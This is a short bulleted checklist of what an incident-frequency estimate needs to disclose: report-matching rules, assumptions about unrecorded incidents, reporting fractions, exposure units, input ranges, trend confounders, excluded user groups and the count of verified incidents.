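- the rule for matching reports, the full table of overlaps, and the totals under a stricter and a more lenient rule;
- the assumption that connects recorded incidents to unrecorded ones, the reason for believing it, and the totals if it is wrong by a stated amount;
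- the origin of any reporting fraction, including the users and the severity of incident for which someone measured it;
- the unit of exposure, what the source actually counts, and every step from that count to active use;
- the range for each input, whether it comes from data or judgment, and how the analyst combined the ranges;
- for a trend, any change in sources, counting rules, publicity or the mix of model versions between the two periods;
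- the groups of users that the estimate leaves out, such as people whose machines are never online;
- the number of distinct, verified incidents, which remains valid if every assumption fails.
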